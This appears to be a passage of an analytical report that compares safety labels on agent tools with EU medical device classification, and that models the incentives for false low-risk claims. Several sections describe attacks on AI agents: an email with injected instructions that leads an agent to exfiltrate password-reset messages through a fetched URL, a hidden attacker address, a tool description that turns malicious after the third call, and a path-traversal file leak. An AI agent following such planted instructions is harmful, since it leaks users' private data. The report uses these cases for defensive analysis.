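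A second automated review helps most when it comes from a different system. For Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent built on Google's Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in 19,000 MCP repositories, and a second agent using the same model kept just over 15,000 of them. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then reviewed a random sample of 2,287 and upheld only 438, which the company passed to human reviewers. However, *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that three scanners flagged largely different sets of agent skills (packages of instructions and scripts) in one registry, and concludes that disputed cases frequently need human judgement.

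People can also miss attacks hidden in code. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example attack in which a server for Google Maps assembles a second internet address from character codes. A reviewer who searches the code for suspicious addresses will not find it, but when the tool runs, it sends its request to the attacker's machine.

### Running the tool

In a functional test, the assessor fills a dummy account with known data, calls each tool and compares the account before and after, much as *CAREFUL-Bench* did with its functions. Such a test can be hard to arrange on commercial services. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a Slack tool that updates user groups, which exist only in paid workspaces. The assessor also needs a credential with the right permission and a role that allows managing groups. If any of these is missing, the call fails and the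 assessor learns nothing about the tool's effects.

Testing cannot prove that a read-only label is true, although one deleted file is enough to prove it false. If an assessor makes 300 varied calls and sees no change, the true rate of changes in calls of that sort is probably below 1% (roughly 3 divided by 300, at 95% confidence). That bound does not cover behaviour that depends on the date, the user or the number of calls. Bühler and colleagues describe an attack in which a weather tool's description turns malicious after the third call, so an assessor who called it twice would pass it. The assessor also cannot see records that a remote operator keeps on its own machines, although the protocol's strict definition of "read-only" covers data in any system.

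For local servers, an assessor can observe more by running the program in a sandbox, a confined environment that blocks or records its access to files and the network. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, used one to look for tools that can read files outside their proper scope. They planted a fake password file outside the folder each tool was supposed to use, then ran three tests:

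1. A malicious request without the sandbox, to see whether the reply contained the planted secret.
2. An ordinary request inside the sandbox, to see whether the tool still worked.
3. The malicious request again inside the sandbox, to see whether the secret stayed put.

Anthropic's Git server failed the first test. Its `git_add` tool, which prepares files in a project folder for saving to the project's history, accepted a path to a file outside the folder, and a second tool then displayed that file's contents. Anthropic has since fixed this.

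The team confirmed 150 such cases, but its method has large gaps for anyone certifying labels. The team mainly searched replies for leaked text and did not systematically test for unauthorised writing or deletion, which matters most for a read-only hint. The method also works only on servers that the assessor can install. The team tried to start only 34.2% of the 21,097 servers in its catalogue, partly because it had excluded remote services and servers without available code. Of the servers it tried, 86.3% of those written in Python started, but only 11.9% of those written in Rust did.

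### Effects and risk

Assessors can certify a tool's effects more easily than its risk because others can reproduce the effects. If a test call removes a file, a second assessor who repeats the call will see the same result. A risk rating also requires judging how bad the effect would be. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses a scale from 1, for read-only tools without side effects, to 5, for large-scale harm or severe loss of privacy. Its raters consider how far the damage could spread, whether anyone could undo it and how sensitive the data is. When ratings from three language models differ by two levels or more, a person reviews the case.

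People and models can still agree well on many such judgements. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), a model and human annotators labelled the security attributes of 80 tools almost identically (a kappa of 0.95), though they disagreed about a web-browsing tool, which the people considered more sensitive. Yan's three annotators agreed about as closely on how sensitive a tool's data is as on what the tool does. So the main difficulty in judging risk is that a tool's description and code do not contain the facts about the user's situation, rather than that experts see tools differently.

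In one group of Yan's experiment with ordinary users, 34 people supervised a simulated agent and approved or refused each of its actions. They all saw the same plain description of a request to read recent bank transactions, which went beyond the agent's assigned task. Although the request's effect was clear, 12 people allowed it and 22 refused.

### An email search that is harmless alone

A tool's risk can change with the other tools in the session, even when the user and the task stay the same. The Model Context Protocol blog uses `search_emails` as an example and describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone who controls any of the content it reads.

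Suppose an agent's only tool is `search_emails`. It can find private messages and show them to their owner, which does little harm. Now the user adds a tool that fetches web pages. An attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction to find password-reset messages and put their text into a web address. When the user asks for last month's invoices, the search also returns the attacker's email, and the agent follows the instruction. It searches again, then requests a page on the attacker's site with the stolen text in the address. The mailbox supplies both the private data and the untrusted content, since anyone can send email to it.

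Both tools could accurately be labeled `readOnlyHint: true`, because searching and fetching need not modify anything. A host that skips approval for read-only tools would show no dialog at any step. An assessor could verify both labels correctly and the theft would still succeed. Shen and colleagues describe a similar attack involving real tools in early 2025. Attackers placed malicious files in public GitHub repositories, and when a developer's assistant read one, it used a second tool to send out data from private repositories.

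Certifying combinations of tools one by one is impractical. The 98,291 tools in Trofimov and Novikov's census make about 4.8 billion pairs, and a leak may require three tools. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of skills that become risky together, used two language models to rate each sampled case and a person to audit it, which would be far too slow at that scale. An assessor could instead certify whether each tool reads private data, whether it returns text that outsiders can write, and whether it can send data out. The host, which has a record of what else the user has connected, could then require approval before a session combines all three capabilities. The current hints cover these capabilities only in part, through `openWorldHint`.

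### Intended purpose

Medical device law also has to classify products whose danger depends on their use. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation applies its classification rules to a device's "intended purpose", the use that the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions and in its advertising. An assessor therefore doesn't have to consider every way a doctor might use the device.

The comparison holds in part, because a tool author could also declare that `search_emails` is for sessions that cannot send data out. An assessor could then examine that specific claim, and a host that combined the tool with a web fetcher would be using it outside its stated purpose.

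The Regulation's approach to combinations of devices fits agent tools less well. When a manufacturer intends a device for use with another, the Regulation classifies each device separately but also requires the whole combination to be safe, with any restrictions stated on the label or in the instructions. That works if the manufacturer knows which other devices are likely to be used. The developer of an email tool cannot know which of thousands of other tools a user will install next week, and the model chooses among them during the task without a trained professional reading the instructions first.

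Software has one advantage here, because a host can check the list of connected tools and refuse the call, whereas a device maker prints "do not use with" on a leaflet and hopes that the hospital complies. An intended purpose for tools would therefore be most useful as a condition that the host's software can test, since a paragraph of instructions would mostly go unread.

### Labels that a technical limit can make true

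An assessor cannot prove by testing that a tool never writes, but a host can prevent it from writing. If the operating system gives a local server read-only access to the user's files, the server cannot change them, even if its author was careless or lied.

Bühler and colleagues built a system that does this. Each server comes with a manifest, a list of the kinds of access it needs. The system starts the server in a container with no privileges and grants only the access that the manifest lists and the user has approved. It can limit a server to reading one folder or contacting a short list of internet addresses. The Google Maps server with the hidden address could run under such a list, but its request to the attacker would fail. The checks added 0.6 milliseconds on average.

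How far such limits reach differs from hint to hint. Only the values that remove a safeguard need enforcing.

| Claim | Limit on a local server | Limit on access to an online account | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint: true` | Read-only files, no network | A credential that permits only reading | Changes to the operator's own records |
| `destructiveHint: false` | New files allowed, overwriting and deletion blocked | A create-only permission, if the service has one | Harmful additions, such as an email sent in error |
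| `openWorldHint: false` | No network, or approved addresses only | None that the user controls | Leaks through an approved address |
| `idempotentHint: true` | None | None | Duplicate effects when a call is repeated |

`destructiveHint: false` is hard to enforce through permissions, because permission to write a file commonly includes permission to overwrite it. Bühler and colleagues list writing and deleting as separate kinds of access but accept that some systems will treat them as one. Permissions cannot enforce `idempotentHint` at all. If a host retries a `create_invoice` call after a timeout, the second call needs the same access as the first, and only the server's own code can detect the repetition.

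Somebody also has to set each limit correctly. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests from source code and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct as written. People soon notice a limit that is too tight because the tool stops working, but they may miss one that is too loose. Huang and colleagues report that the sandbox contained all 150 of their confirmed cases, but a case had to be contained to count as confirmed, so this is not a success rate. They did not measure how accurately their system set the boundaries.

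Users cannot put someone else's remote server in a sandbox, but they can limit the credential they give it. Slack, for example, refuses to update a user group unless the caller's credential includes permission to write to user groups. Without that permission, the tool cannot change the groups, however it is labeled. The server's operator can still copy everything the credential allows it to read.

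## Who sets a medical device's risk class and why makers aim low

Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation (Regulation 2017/745), choosing the lowest risk class can save a manufacturer more than a year of waiting for a notified body. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to interpret the classification rules in favor of a lower class.

### From intended purpose to risk class

The manufacturer first states the device's intended purpose, including in its own assessment of the medical evidence, called the clinical evaluation. According to *Classification of medical devices*, a guide from Norway's regulator, DMP, a device keeps its class even if doctors start using it for something riskier.

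The manufacturer then compares this purpose with the 22 classification rules in Annex VIII of the Regulation. If several rules apply, the manufacturer must use the one that gives the highest class, and a device with several intended uses takes the class of the riskiest use. Software that drives another device takes that device's class, while independent software is classified separately.

A wound dressing's risk class depends heavily on its stated purpose. Under Rule 4, a dressing meant simply to act as a barrier or soak up fluid is class I. One meant mainly to control moisture and other conditions around the wound is class IIa, and one meant mainly for deep wounds that have to heal from the bottom up is class IIb. A manufacturer could sell fairly similar foam dressings under all three descriptions.

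The class then determines who has to examine the device before sale:

| Class | Risk | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain class I | Low | None |
| Class I, but sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Low | A notified body examines that aspect only |
| IIa | Moderate | Notified body |
| IIb | Moderate to high | Notified body |
| III | High | Notified body |

The manufacturer also enters the class in the EU's device database, a duty that would continue under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025). A buyer who looks up a plain class I device there finds only the class the manufacturer claimed.

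### Who can question the class

When a manufacturer applies for certification, the notified body has to verify the device's class. It would therefore check a manufacturer's claim that a class III implant is class IIb, but a manufacturer that claims plain class I for a class IIa app never has to apply, so no notified body checks the claim.

This design has a practical justification. Huusko, Kinnunen and Saranto (2023), in *Medical device regulation (MDR) in health technology enterprises*, report more than 500,000 medical devices on the EU market. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) reports 51 notified bodies under the Regulation. If every device needed a certificate, each body would have to handle roughly 10,000. Many class I products are simple, such as bandages and wheelchairs, and reviewing them all would delay the review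 of higher-risk devices such as pacemakers.

Under Article 51 of the Regulation, if a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the competent authority of the country where the manufacturer has its registered office decides. If the notified body is in another country, the competent authority must first consult the authority that designated that body. A plain class I device has no notified body, so this kind of dispute cannot arise.

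A competent authority can still challenge a maker's claim that its device is class I once the device is on sale. The Commission can also decide how the rules apply to a device or group of devices, at a member state's request or on its own initiative. It can move devices to a different class if new evidence about public health calls for it, but like the other measures, this depends on someone noticing a problem first.

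National authorities already consult one another on difficult cases through the Helsinki procedure. In December 2025, the Commission proposed writing the procedure into law and letting authorities ask expert panels for opinions. According to the Council of the European Union's June progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), member states broadly welcomed this, though several wanted a simpler procedure to avoid bottlenecks. The change should make decisions more consistent across countries, but it would not by itself bring more wrongly classified devices to an authority's attention.

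### Rule 11 and a dosing app

Software has its own classification rule, Rule 11. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors bodily processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is class I.

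Before applying Rule 11, the manufacturer has to decide whether the software is a medical device. The criteria are in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), which national regulators wrote together. Software does not qualify if it only stores or transmits data, or if it gives general treatment advice that isn't specific to individual patients. The decision does not depend on the risk of harm, including harm from a malfunction, so a dangerous program can fall outside the Regulation.

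Suppose a small company is developing an app for people who inject insulin. The table shows how the app's risk class could change with the purpose the company states.

| Stated purpose | Reasoning | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Shows published guidelines on insulin doses | General information, not for an individual patient | Not a medical device |
| Helps patients cope with diabetes through lessons and exercises | A medical purpose, but no information for a particular treatment decision | I |
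| Monitors a patient's glucose level over time | Monitors a bodily process | IIa, or IIb if a change could mean immediate danger |
| Recommends the patient's next insulin dose | Informs a treatment decision, and a wrong dose can do serious harm | IIb or III |
| Calculates the dose and makes a pump deliver it | A closed-loop system, which Rule 22 places in the highest class | III |

If the app offers lessons and also recommends a dose, the dose recommendation determines its class, because the riskiest use prevails. But the company could call the recommendation a "worked example" and tell users to ask their doctor, without changing the code or the number on the screen. A regulator who examined the app would probably reject that description, but if the company claims class I, no regulator has to examine it before sale.

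The boundary between classes IIb and III is also open to argument. An insulin overdose can kill, so a literal reading would put any dose recommendation in class III. The company could answer that users compare the recommended dose with their usual one and would notice a lethal amount. At least a notified body would review that argument, since devices in both classes need a notified body's approval.

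A tool developer has less room than a device manufacturer to change a risk label by changing the product's description. `delete_file` deletes files however its developer describes it, so a read-only label on it is false. A device manufacturer can sometimes lower the class honestly by giving up a use, for instance by removing the dose recommendation and selling only the lessons. Down-classification is therefore harder to prove for devices, because an authority has to show that the manufacturer really intends the riskier use.

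Elunurm's master's thesis, *mHealth application as a class I medical device* (2023), analysed the stated purposes of mobile apps that manufacturers had registered as class I in the EU database. Most of these apps were for patients only and aimed to ease a condition, commonly through digital sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. Elunurm concluded that apps for monitoring bodily processes at home belong in class IIa and those for monitoring vital signs in class IIb, and used the findings to write guidance for other manufacturers. Since nobody had to check the class I entries before the apps went on sale, such guidance may pass on earlier manufacturers' mistakes.

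### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

Rule 11 moved many apps out of class I, where the older directive had allowed them. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes that would move some software, reusable surgical instruments and accessories to active implants to lower classes. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the main benefit for products that drop to class I is that they would no longer need a notified body. A Commission official quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, said the aim was to match the class of software more closely to its clinical risk.

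Specialists disagree about what the new wording would do. *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, by the compliance vendor deGRANDSON, predicts that the vast majority of medical software would fall into class I and that its makers would declare conformity themselves. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*, by the industry association COCIR, says that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing", key terms in the proposed rule, are too open to interpretation.

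This disagreement matters because the manufacturer applies the rule first, and often alone. A company that prefers the vendor's reading could put its app in class I in good faith and start selling it. If an authority later preferred the stricter reading, the app would have been on the market without the review it needed. Clear wording would help even if the rule became more lenient, because authorities could then tell a wrong class from a defensible one.

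The proposal is not yet law. In June 2026, member states had not yet agreed a common position on it in the Council of the European Union. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) announced a parliamentary vote for December, and Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* has since reported that Parliament's health committee adopted its position. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. Manufacturers have to apply the current Rule 11 until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text.

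### How the United States classifies devices

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 types of device into classes I, II and III, and a manufacturer looks for the type that fits its product. The FDA lists drug-dose calculators in class II, for example, so a company selling an insulin app as a dose calculator would not have to judge for itself how much harm a wrong dose could do.

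For most class II types, the manufacturer submits a 510(k) to the FDA, arguing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. FDA staff review that comparison before the product reaches the market. The riskiest devices need a fuller review called premarket approval. Svempe (2024), in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, cites annual averages of 2,982 for 510(k)s and 38 for premarket approvals between 2015 and 2020.

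In the United States, a product that fits no existing type starts in class III, and its manufacturer can ask the FDA to place it lower. Rule 11 has the opposite default, with medical software that matches none of its descriptions placed in class I. The American default is closer to MCP's pessimistic default.

American manufacturers can still aim for a low risk class. Most class I types are exempt from review before sale, so a manufacturer that matches its product to an exempt type only has to register with the FDA and list the product. The agency doesn't have to confirm the match first. But the manufacturer has to choose the published description that fits its product, and an authority can refute a wrong choice more easily than an optimistic estimate of risk.

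A fixed list also has to keep up with new products. Svempe cites Stern's finding that the first company to bring out a new kind of device waits about 34% longer for approval than the company that follows it. An equivalent list for agent tools might contain types such as "deletes files" and "searches the web", each with its four hints already set. It would work well for common tools, but somebody would have to classify the unusual ones, and developers can publish a new kind of tool in an afternoon.

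### When a lower class pays

Elunurm describes self-declaration as "faster, cheaper, and simpler" for manufacturers than certification. Suppose a manufacturer is considering class I for an app that belongs in class IIa. Let B be the benefit of claiming the lower class, p the chance that an authority detects the false claim, and F the manufacturer's total loss if that happens. The manufacturer keeps B if nobody notices, and otherwise ends up with B minus F. On average it gains

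(1 − p) × B + p × (B − F) = B − pF

The false claim is therefore profitable when B is greater than p times F. F includes any fine, the cost of withdrawing the product, lost sales, compensation to injured patients and the cost of the review that the manufacturer tried to avoid. The Regulation leaves fines to the member states, so F depends partly on the country.

Much of B comes from avoiding the wait. According to figures Svempe cites from the industry association MedTech Europe, certification under the Regulation takes 13 to 18 months, twice as long as before. Notified bodies also charge fees, which they must publish, but the bill depends on the device and how many hours the review takes.

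In a survey by the company Climedo Health, which Svempe also cites, 44% of respondents expected the Regulation to add costs of 5% of their annual turnover, and another 44% expected 1% to 5%. These figures cover every new requirement, including some that also apply to class I devices, so they overstate what a manufacturer saves by avoiding a notified body.

A hypothetical company has an annual turnover of €1 million and expects a new app to earn a profit of €20,000 a month. A wait of 13 to 18 months would cost it €260,000 to €360,000. Adding 5% of turnover as a generous allowance for fees and paperwork brings B to between €310,000 and €410,000. The table shows how large F must be to make the false claim unprofitable.

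| Chance of detection (p) | F needed if B is €310,000 | F needed if B is €410,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €620,000 | €820,000 |
| 20% | €1.55 million | €2.05 million |
| 5% | €6.2 million | €8.2 million |
| 1% | €31 million | €41 million |

The turnover and monthly profit are invented, and the calculation treats every month of waiting as lost profit. If the app would sell as well a year later, the delay costs much less. An industry association also has an interest in showing that certification is slow. But even if B were only €155,000, a company with a 5% chance of being caught would be deterred only if it stood to lose €3.1 million, about three times its annual turnover.

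A small company may not be able to lose that much. If it is worth €2 million, its owners lose at most €2 million when it fails, unless the law also punishes them personally. With B at €310,000, the authority would have to detect more than 15.5% of false claims to deter them, and raising the fine above the company's value would make no difference. Small and medium-sized companies make up around 90% of the medical device industry, according to the European Commission.

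Regulators can also reduce B. The Commission's proposal would lower notified-body fees for small manufacturers and lighten the review of class IIa and IIb devices. The Commission estimates that its simplification measures together would save more than €3 billion a year. Spread evenly over Europe's roughly 38,000 medical technology companies, that would be about €79,000 each, although some of the savings would go to others. Several member states worry that the fee cuts could endanger the finances of notified bodies, especially small ones.

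The same proposal could lower p for manufacturers that already have a notified body, because it would limit unannounced audits to cases with a specific cause for concern. It is hard to predict whether this would encourage cheating more than cheaper certification would discourage it. The change in audits hardly matters for a device claimed to be plain class I, since no notified body was going to visit anyway.

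Some companies avoid the classes altogether. Huusko and colleagues cite a study in which costs and paperwork led some small firms to concentrate on "non-medical" products. That can be an honest choice. However, Elunurm cites research by Pashkov and colleagues, who found that some health apps in online stores could count as medical devices, though their makers had not even completed a self-declaration. The formula also covers these apps, but B is even larger because the maker skips the class I paperwork too.

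The formula shows when a false claim is profitable, but it doesn't estimate how many manufacturers make one. Some would refuse on principle, and others may choose the wrong class without making the calculation. Even so, a company that stands to gain €300,000 from one reading of an unclear rule will probably find that reading more convincing than a disinterested expert would.

### The same calculation for a tool author

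For a tool author, B is the extra use that comes from fewer approval dialogs. Suppose an author has 2,000 subscribers paying €5 a month for a server that includes a tool that overwrites files, and 100 of them would leave if they had to approve every call to it. If hosts skip the dialog for read-only tools, falsely labelling this tool read-only is worth €6,000 a year to the author.

Suppose also that a directory would remove the server if it discovered the false label, which would cost the author half a year's revenue, or €60,000. The author then profits from lying as long as the chance of detection is below 10%. A directory that ran the tool once on a test folder and compared the files before and after might well catch the lie more often than that, so a fairly cheap check could be enough to deter a commercial author.

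The result is different for an author who has no revenue to lose. Someone who publishes a free server may want more users to build a reputation, or may just want the complaints about dialogs to stop. If someone finds that the label is false, the author can correct it in a minute and call it a mistake. F is then close to zero and probably smaller than B, in which case even certain detection would not deter the author. Only a check before the host relies on the label would help, because it removes the benefit.

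B is small for most tool authors today because most hosts ignore labels, and a false label saves no dialogs in those hosts. If more hosts start to rely on labels, false labels will become more valuable.

In Yao and colleagues' recalculation, 5.4% of destructive pairs would run without approval if every host asked unless a label marked the tool as safe. That figure is likely to be too low for a world in which hosts had used this default for a year or two, because it is based on labels written while most hosts ignored them. Under the stricter default, developers of unlabelled tools would have a new reason to mark them safe. Many would do so truthfully, since most tools are harmless, but some developers of destructive tools would probably mark theirs safe too.

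### Pressure toward a higher class

Manufacturers sometimes choose a class that is too high. Svempe lists uncertainty about the correct class among the problems that software makers face, and a cautious company may respond by choosing the stricter one. This means a longer wait, but it avoids the risk that an authority later takes the product off the market.

The formula can describe this choice with one more term. Let q be the chance that an authority examining the device would consider class I wrong. The expected loss from claiming class I is then p × q × F. Suppose p and q are both 30%, and F is €5 million because the company is large and a scandal would hurt its other products. The expected loss is €450,000, more than the €310,000 to €410,000 the company would save, so it would choose class IIa even though it believed class I was probably correct.

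Higher penalties can therefore make careful companies over-classify while doing little to deter a small company that has nothing more to lose. Over-classified devices also take up notified bodies' time, which lengthens the wait for everyone else and so increases B. Clearer rules reduce q for honest companies without helping dishonest ones.

A tool author can over-classify a harmless tool simply by leaving it unlabelled. Unlike a device manufacturer, the author doesn't spend money or wait in a queue as a result, but users see unnecessary dialogs.

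## How often self-declared classes and marks turn out wrong

Regulators in Norway, Sweden and Australia have found medical devices that their makers had placed in too low a class, but their published accounts don't include a rate. Researchers and regulators have instead measured two related faults, selling a product with no CE marking and selling one that fails a test. Those rates range from 15% to 99%, and much of the spread comes from how each sample was chosen.

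| Fault | Medical device | Agent tool |
|---|---|---|
| No declaration | A dose calculator on sale without a CE marking | `delete_file` with no labels |
| Wrong class | A dose calculator declared class I when the rules put it higher | `delete_file` marked read-only |
| Right class, failing product | A class I face mask that lets fluid through | `delete_file`, honestly labelled, that deletes the wrong file |

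A missing declaration does more harm with devices than with tools. An app works just as well without a CE marking, so its users may never notice the omission, whereas a carefully designed host prompts the user for approval before calling an unlabelled tool.

### Health apps with no CE marking

*Apps under the medical devices legislation* (van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2019), a survey by the Dutch public health institute, RIVM, covered 271 apps from the health and medicine categories of Google's and Apple's stores and from three Dutch websites. It did not target apps suspected of breaking the rules. The researchers read each app's public description to decide whether it was a medical device, and a second assessor checked each decision. They judged 56 to be medical devices and found no CE marking for 36 of those, or 64%.

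The true share may be lower. The team could not look inside 13 of the apps with a doubtful marking, because they cost money, needed a login or had disappeared. If all 13 had a CE marking, the share without one would fall to 23 of 56, or 41%. Some of the apps may also have been meant for other markets and so did not need a CE marking.

The assessors could be wrong as well. They wrote to 16 manufacturers and heard back from three. One persuaded them to change their verdict by showing that its heart-rate app was not a medical device. Another defended its decision to put a CE marking on an app that the assessors thought did not need one. The third said it was in the process of getting the marking. Three replies are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that judging software by its store description can produce a wrong verdict. Checking a tool's label against the tool's own description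 has the same weakness.

The share without a marking was much higher among apps that help clinicians work out drug doses for children, which are a risky kind of app. Koldeweij (2021), in *CE Accreditation and Barriers to CE Marking of Pediatric Drug Calculators*, searched both stores for them in April 2020. Of 632 apps screened, 74 fitted the definition, and only one had a CE marking. Thirteen had more than 100,000 installations each.

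That 99% overstates how many developers ignored European law, because only 18 of the 74 apps came from countries in the European Economic Area and some of the others were never intended for Europe. Still, only one of the 74 apps had a marking, so at least 17 of those 18 had none.

Koldeweij puts these calculators in class I under the directive in force at the time, so their developers needed only a self-declaration. Almost none had made one. Of the twenty developers who answered a survey, eight did not consider their app a medical device. Koldeweij also points to poor knowledge of European rules and to app stores that let developers publish such calculators with few restrictions. Avoiding an outside check can't have been the main motive for failing to self-declare, because class I did not require one.

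### Devices declared in too low a class

The clearest official statement about under-classification comes from Norway's regulator, DMP, which sent a questionnaire to 82 manufacturers, collected information on about 220 software products, and then inspected some manufacturers and reviewed their documents. *Offentlig sammendrag av resultater*, its public summary for 2022 to 2025, reports that manufacturers had under-classified software to avoid certification by a notified body. It also reports that many others did not know their software was a medical device or were deliberately trying to get around the rules. The summary gives no number for any of these groups, so it supports the argument that manufacturers have an incentive to under-classify but does not show how many do.

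Sweden's regulator made written checks on 106 manufacturers that had registered class I devices under the old directive, 65 of them software makers. *Erfarenheter från Läkemedelsverkets tillsyn* (Sjöåker, 2026), a talk by an investigator at the agency, lists the common faults. They included errors in classifying products or in deciding whether they were medical devices at all, as well as out-of-date registrations, missing agreements with a notified body and failure to answer the agency's letter. A general count of "non-compliant" firms could therefore include both a manufacturer that forgot to update its address and one that put a risky product in class I.

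In a Swedish case in 2026, the regulator's inspectors found that class I, where Tandem Health had placed its AI scribe, was too low. The scribe listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. According to Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe*, the inspectors treated the error as minor because the product already had a CE marking and the company was preparing for class IIa certification. This is the company's own account, and a firm that publishes its inspection findings is probably more careful than most.

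Until late 2020, a computer accepted applications to list the lowest-risk medical devices on Australia's register, relying on the supplier's declaration without anyone reading it. *Impact of amendments to the application process* (2023), from the Australian regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), acknowledges that some devices entered the register in too low a class as a result. The TGA cancelled one entry for this reason in January 2020 and, according to its register, another in April. These two cases don't show how many others went unnoticed.

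Since then, suppliers have had to attach the manufacturer's signed declaration, and the regulator audits some applications. In a TGA survey with 52 responses, 56% said they got a decision in less than five working days. So a light check doesn't have to cause the long waits that European manufacturers face for a notified body, although the survey doesn't show how many wrong classes the check catches.

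Error rates are scarce partly because of regulators' priorities. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Supervision of medical devices is ineffective* (2025) found that state supervision was too limited for the size of the market, in part because the regulator had put other tasks first. An authority with few inspectors will usually send them where it expects trouble, so the results are weak evidence about the manufacturers it did not visit.

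### A 73% figure that is not an error rate

Van Drongelen and colleagues also worked out the risk class of their 56 medical apps under both the old directive and the new Regulation. The assessors chose these classes themselves, so the figures do not show what the manufacturers declared.

| Class | Old directive | New Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| I | 33 | 9 |
| IIa | 16 | 35 |
| IIb | 6 | 10 |
| III | 1 | 2 |

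Of the 33 apps in class I under the old directive, 24 would move to a higher class under the new rules, a share that Kyhlstedt (2022) cites as 73% in *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*. The apps' class was correct under the directive, and lawmakers then changed the rules, but a reader could easily take the figure to mean that 73% of class I apps had the wrong class.

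The figure is still useful as a measure of exposure to rule changes. If a manufacturer didn't follow the change, its class I declaration would become wrong even though the app stayed the same. Similarly, if the protocol's maintainers defined "destructive" more precisely, many tool labels that were defensible when written could become false.

Machal's *Impact of Class I Software as Medical Devices (SaMDs) on Public Health* argues that ten class I symptom checkers belong in class IIb under the new rules. All ten had a CE marking. Only two of the manufacturers' websites gave an accuracy figure, 93% in both cases. Machal reasons that the remaining 7% could include people with COVID-19 who would then infect others. The ten apps can't count as confirmed misclassifications, because this is one author's reading of Rule 11 and a manufacturer could reply that an ordinary symptom checker is not meant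 to rule out an infection.

### Face masks that failed their tests

Australia's review of face masks is the largest test of self-declared products among these studies. The country's register listed 102 masks before February 2020 and 1,183 by May, as suppliers responded to the pandemic. After health workers and others complained about quality, the regulator decided to review all 2,276 mask entries on the register.

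Its laboratories tested 1,568 samples from 957 of those entries. To test fluid resistance, they sprayed synthetic blood at the mask and looked for any that came through. They used higher pressure for masks that claimed a higher level of protection. For filtration, they counted fine particles in the air before and after it passed through the mask. The TGA reports these results:

| Test | Samples tested | Share that failed |
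|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection of labelling, design and construction | 1,408 | 44% |
| Fluid resistance | 1,140 | 34% |
| Particle filtration | 372 | 26% |
| Sterility | 20 | 15% |

A class I mask that leaks is still a class I mask, so none of these failures means that a mask was in the wrong class. But the mask tests are closer to tool labels than the class is in one respect, because they check a specific claim. A supplier who sells a respirator as N95 claims that it stops at least 95% of particles, and a laboratory can test that directly, much as an assessor can test whether a tool marked read-only changes a file. The 26% and 34% are the shares of samples that did not meet such a claim.

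The review covered the whole register, but the TGA received samples for laboratory testing from fewer than half of the disposable-mask entries. It gave priority to masks for public buyers, including the national stockpile and state health departments. Suppliers provided some of the samples and could have picked good ones. Hospitals might also have sent in the masks they were worried about, which would bias the results the other way.

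By May 2023, suppliers had withdrawn 1,471 entries and the TGA had cancelled 514, leaving 291. The TGA explains that it may have no evidence either way about a mask whose supplier withdrew it, so the share of entries removed (87%) doesn't measure the share of masks that were bad. Some suppliers probably lost interest when demand fell, and others may have withdrawn to avoid producing test reports.

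Medical software can also perform badly even when its class is correct. Kyhlstedt discusses a review by Freeman and colleagues of apps that assess skin cancer risk from a photograph. The review found poor and variable performance and concluded that the CE marking process did not adequately protect the public. Many such apps were class I under the old directive, so no outsider had to read their documentation. Kyhlstedt blames the class that the old rules assigned, which the makers could have declared honestly.

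### Why a sample of suspects gives too high a rate

An inspector who wants to remove bad products from sale should test the ones that look bad. But the share that fails will then be higher than in the market as a whole. If s is the suspects' share of the market, f is their failure rate and u is the failure rate among all other products, the general rate is

s × f + (1 − s) × u

Duffy (2020), a presentation by an official at the Australian regulator, reports that the regulator's laboratories tested 128 medical devices in the financial year 2019–20 and that 44% failed. Suppose the laboratories tested only suspect devices, and that such devices made up 5% of the market. If 3% of the other devices would also fail, the failure rate across the market is about 5%, and if 20% would fail, it is about 21%. The 44% result fits both rates because the laboratories would have tested none of the other devices.

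In their study of agent tools, Yao and colleagues found that 73% of the flagged tools they examined were destructive, compared with 21% of all tools in the 40 repositories they listed in full. Treating the flagged tools as a typical sample would therefore overestimate the share of destructive tools more than threefold.

Much of the evidence on ordinary CE-marked goods does not show how often they fail. European authorities run joint campaigns to buy and test products. DMP describes one from 2024 that covered 17 product groups, to which Norway contributed two dermal fillers and two dental implants. Norway's four samples could reveal a dangerous product, but they are too few to establish a failure rate. Authorities also tend to choose product groups where they already expect problems, so even a random sample within a group would not represent CE-marked goods in general.

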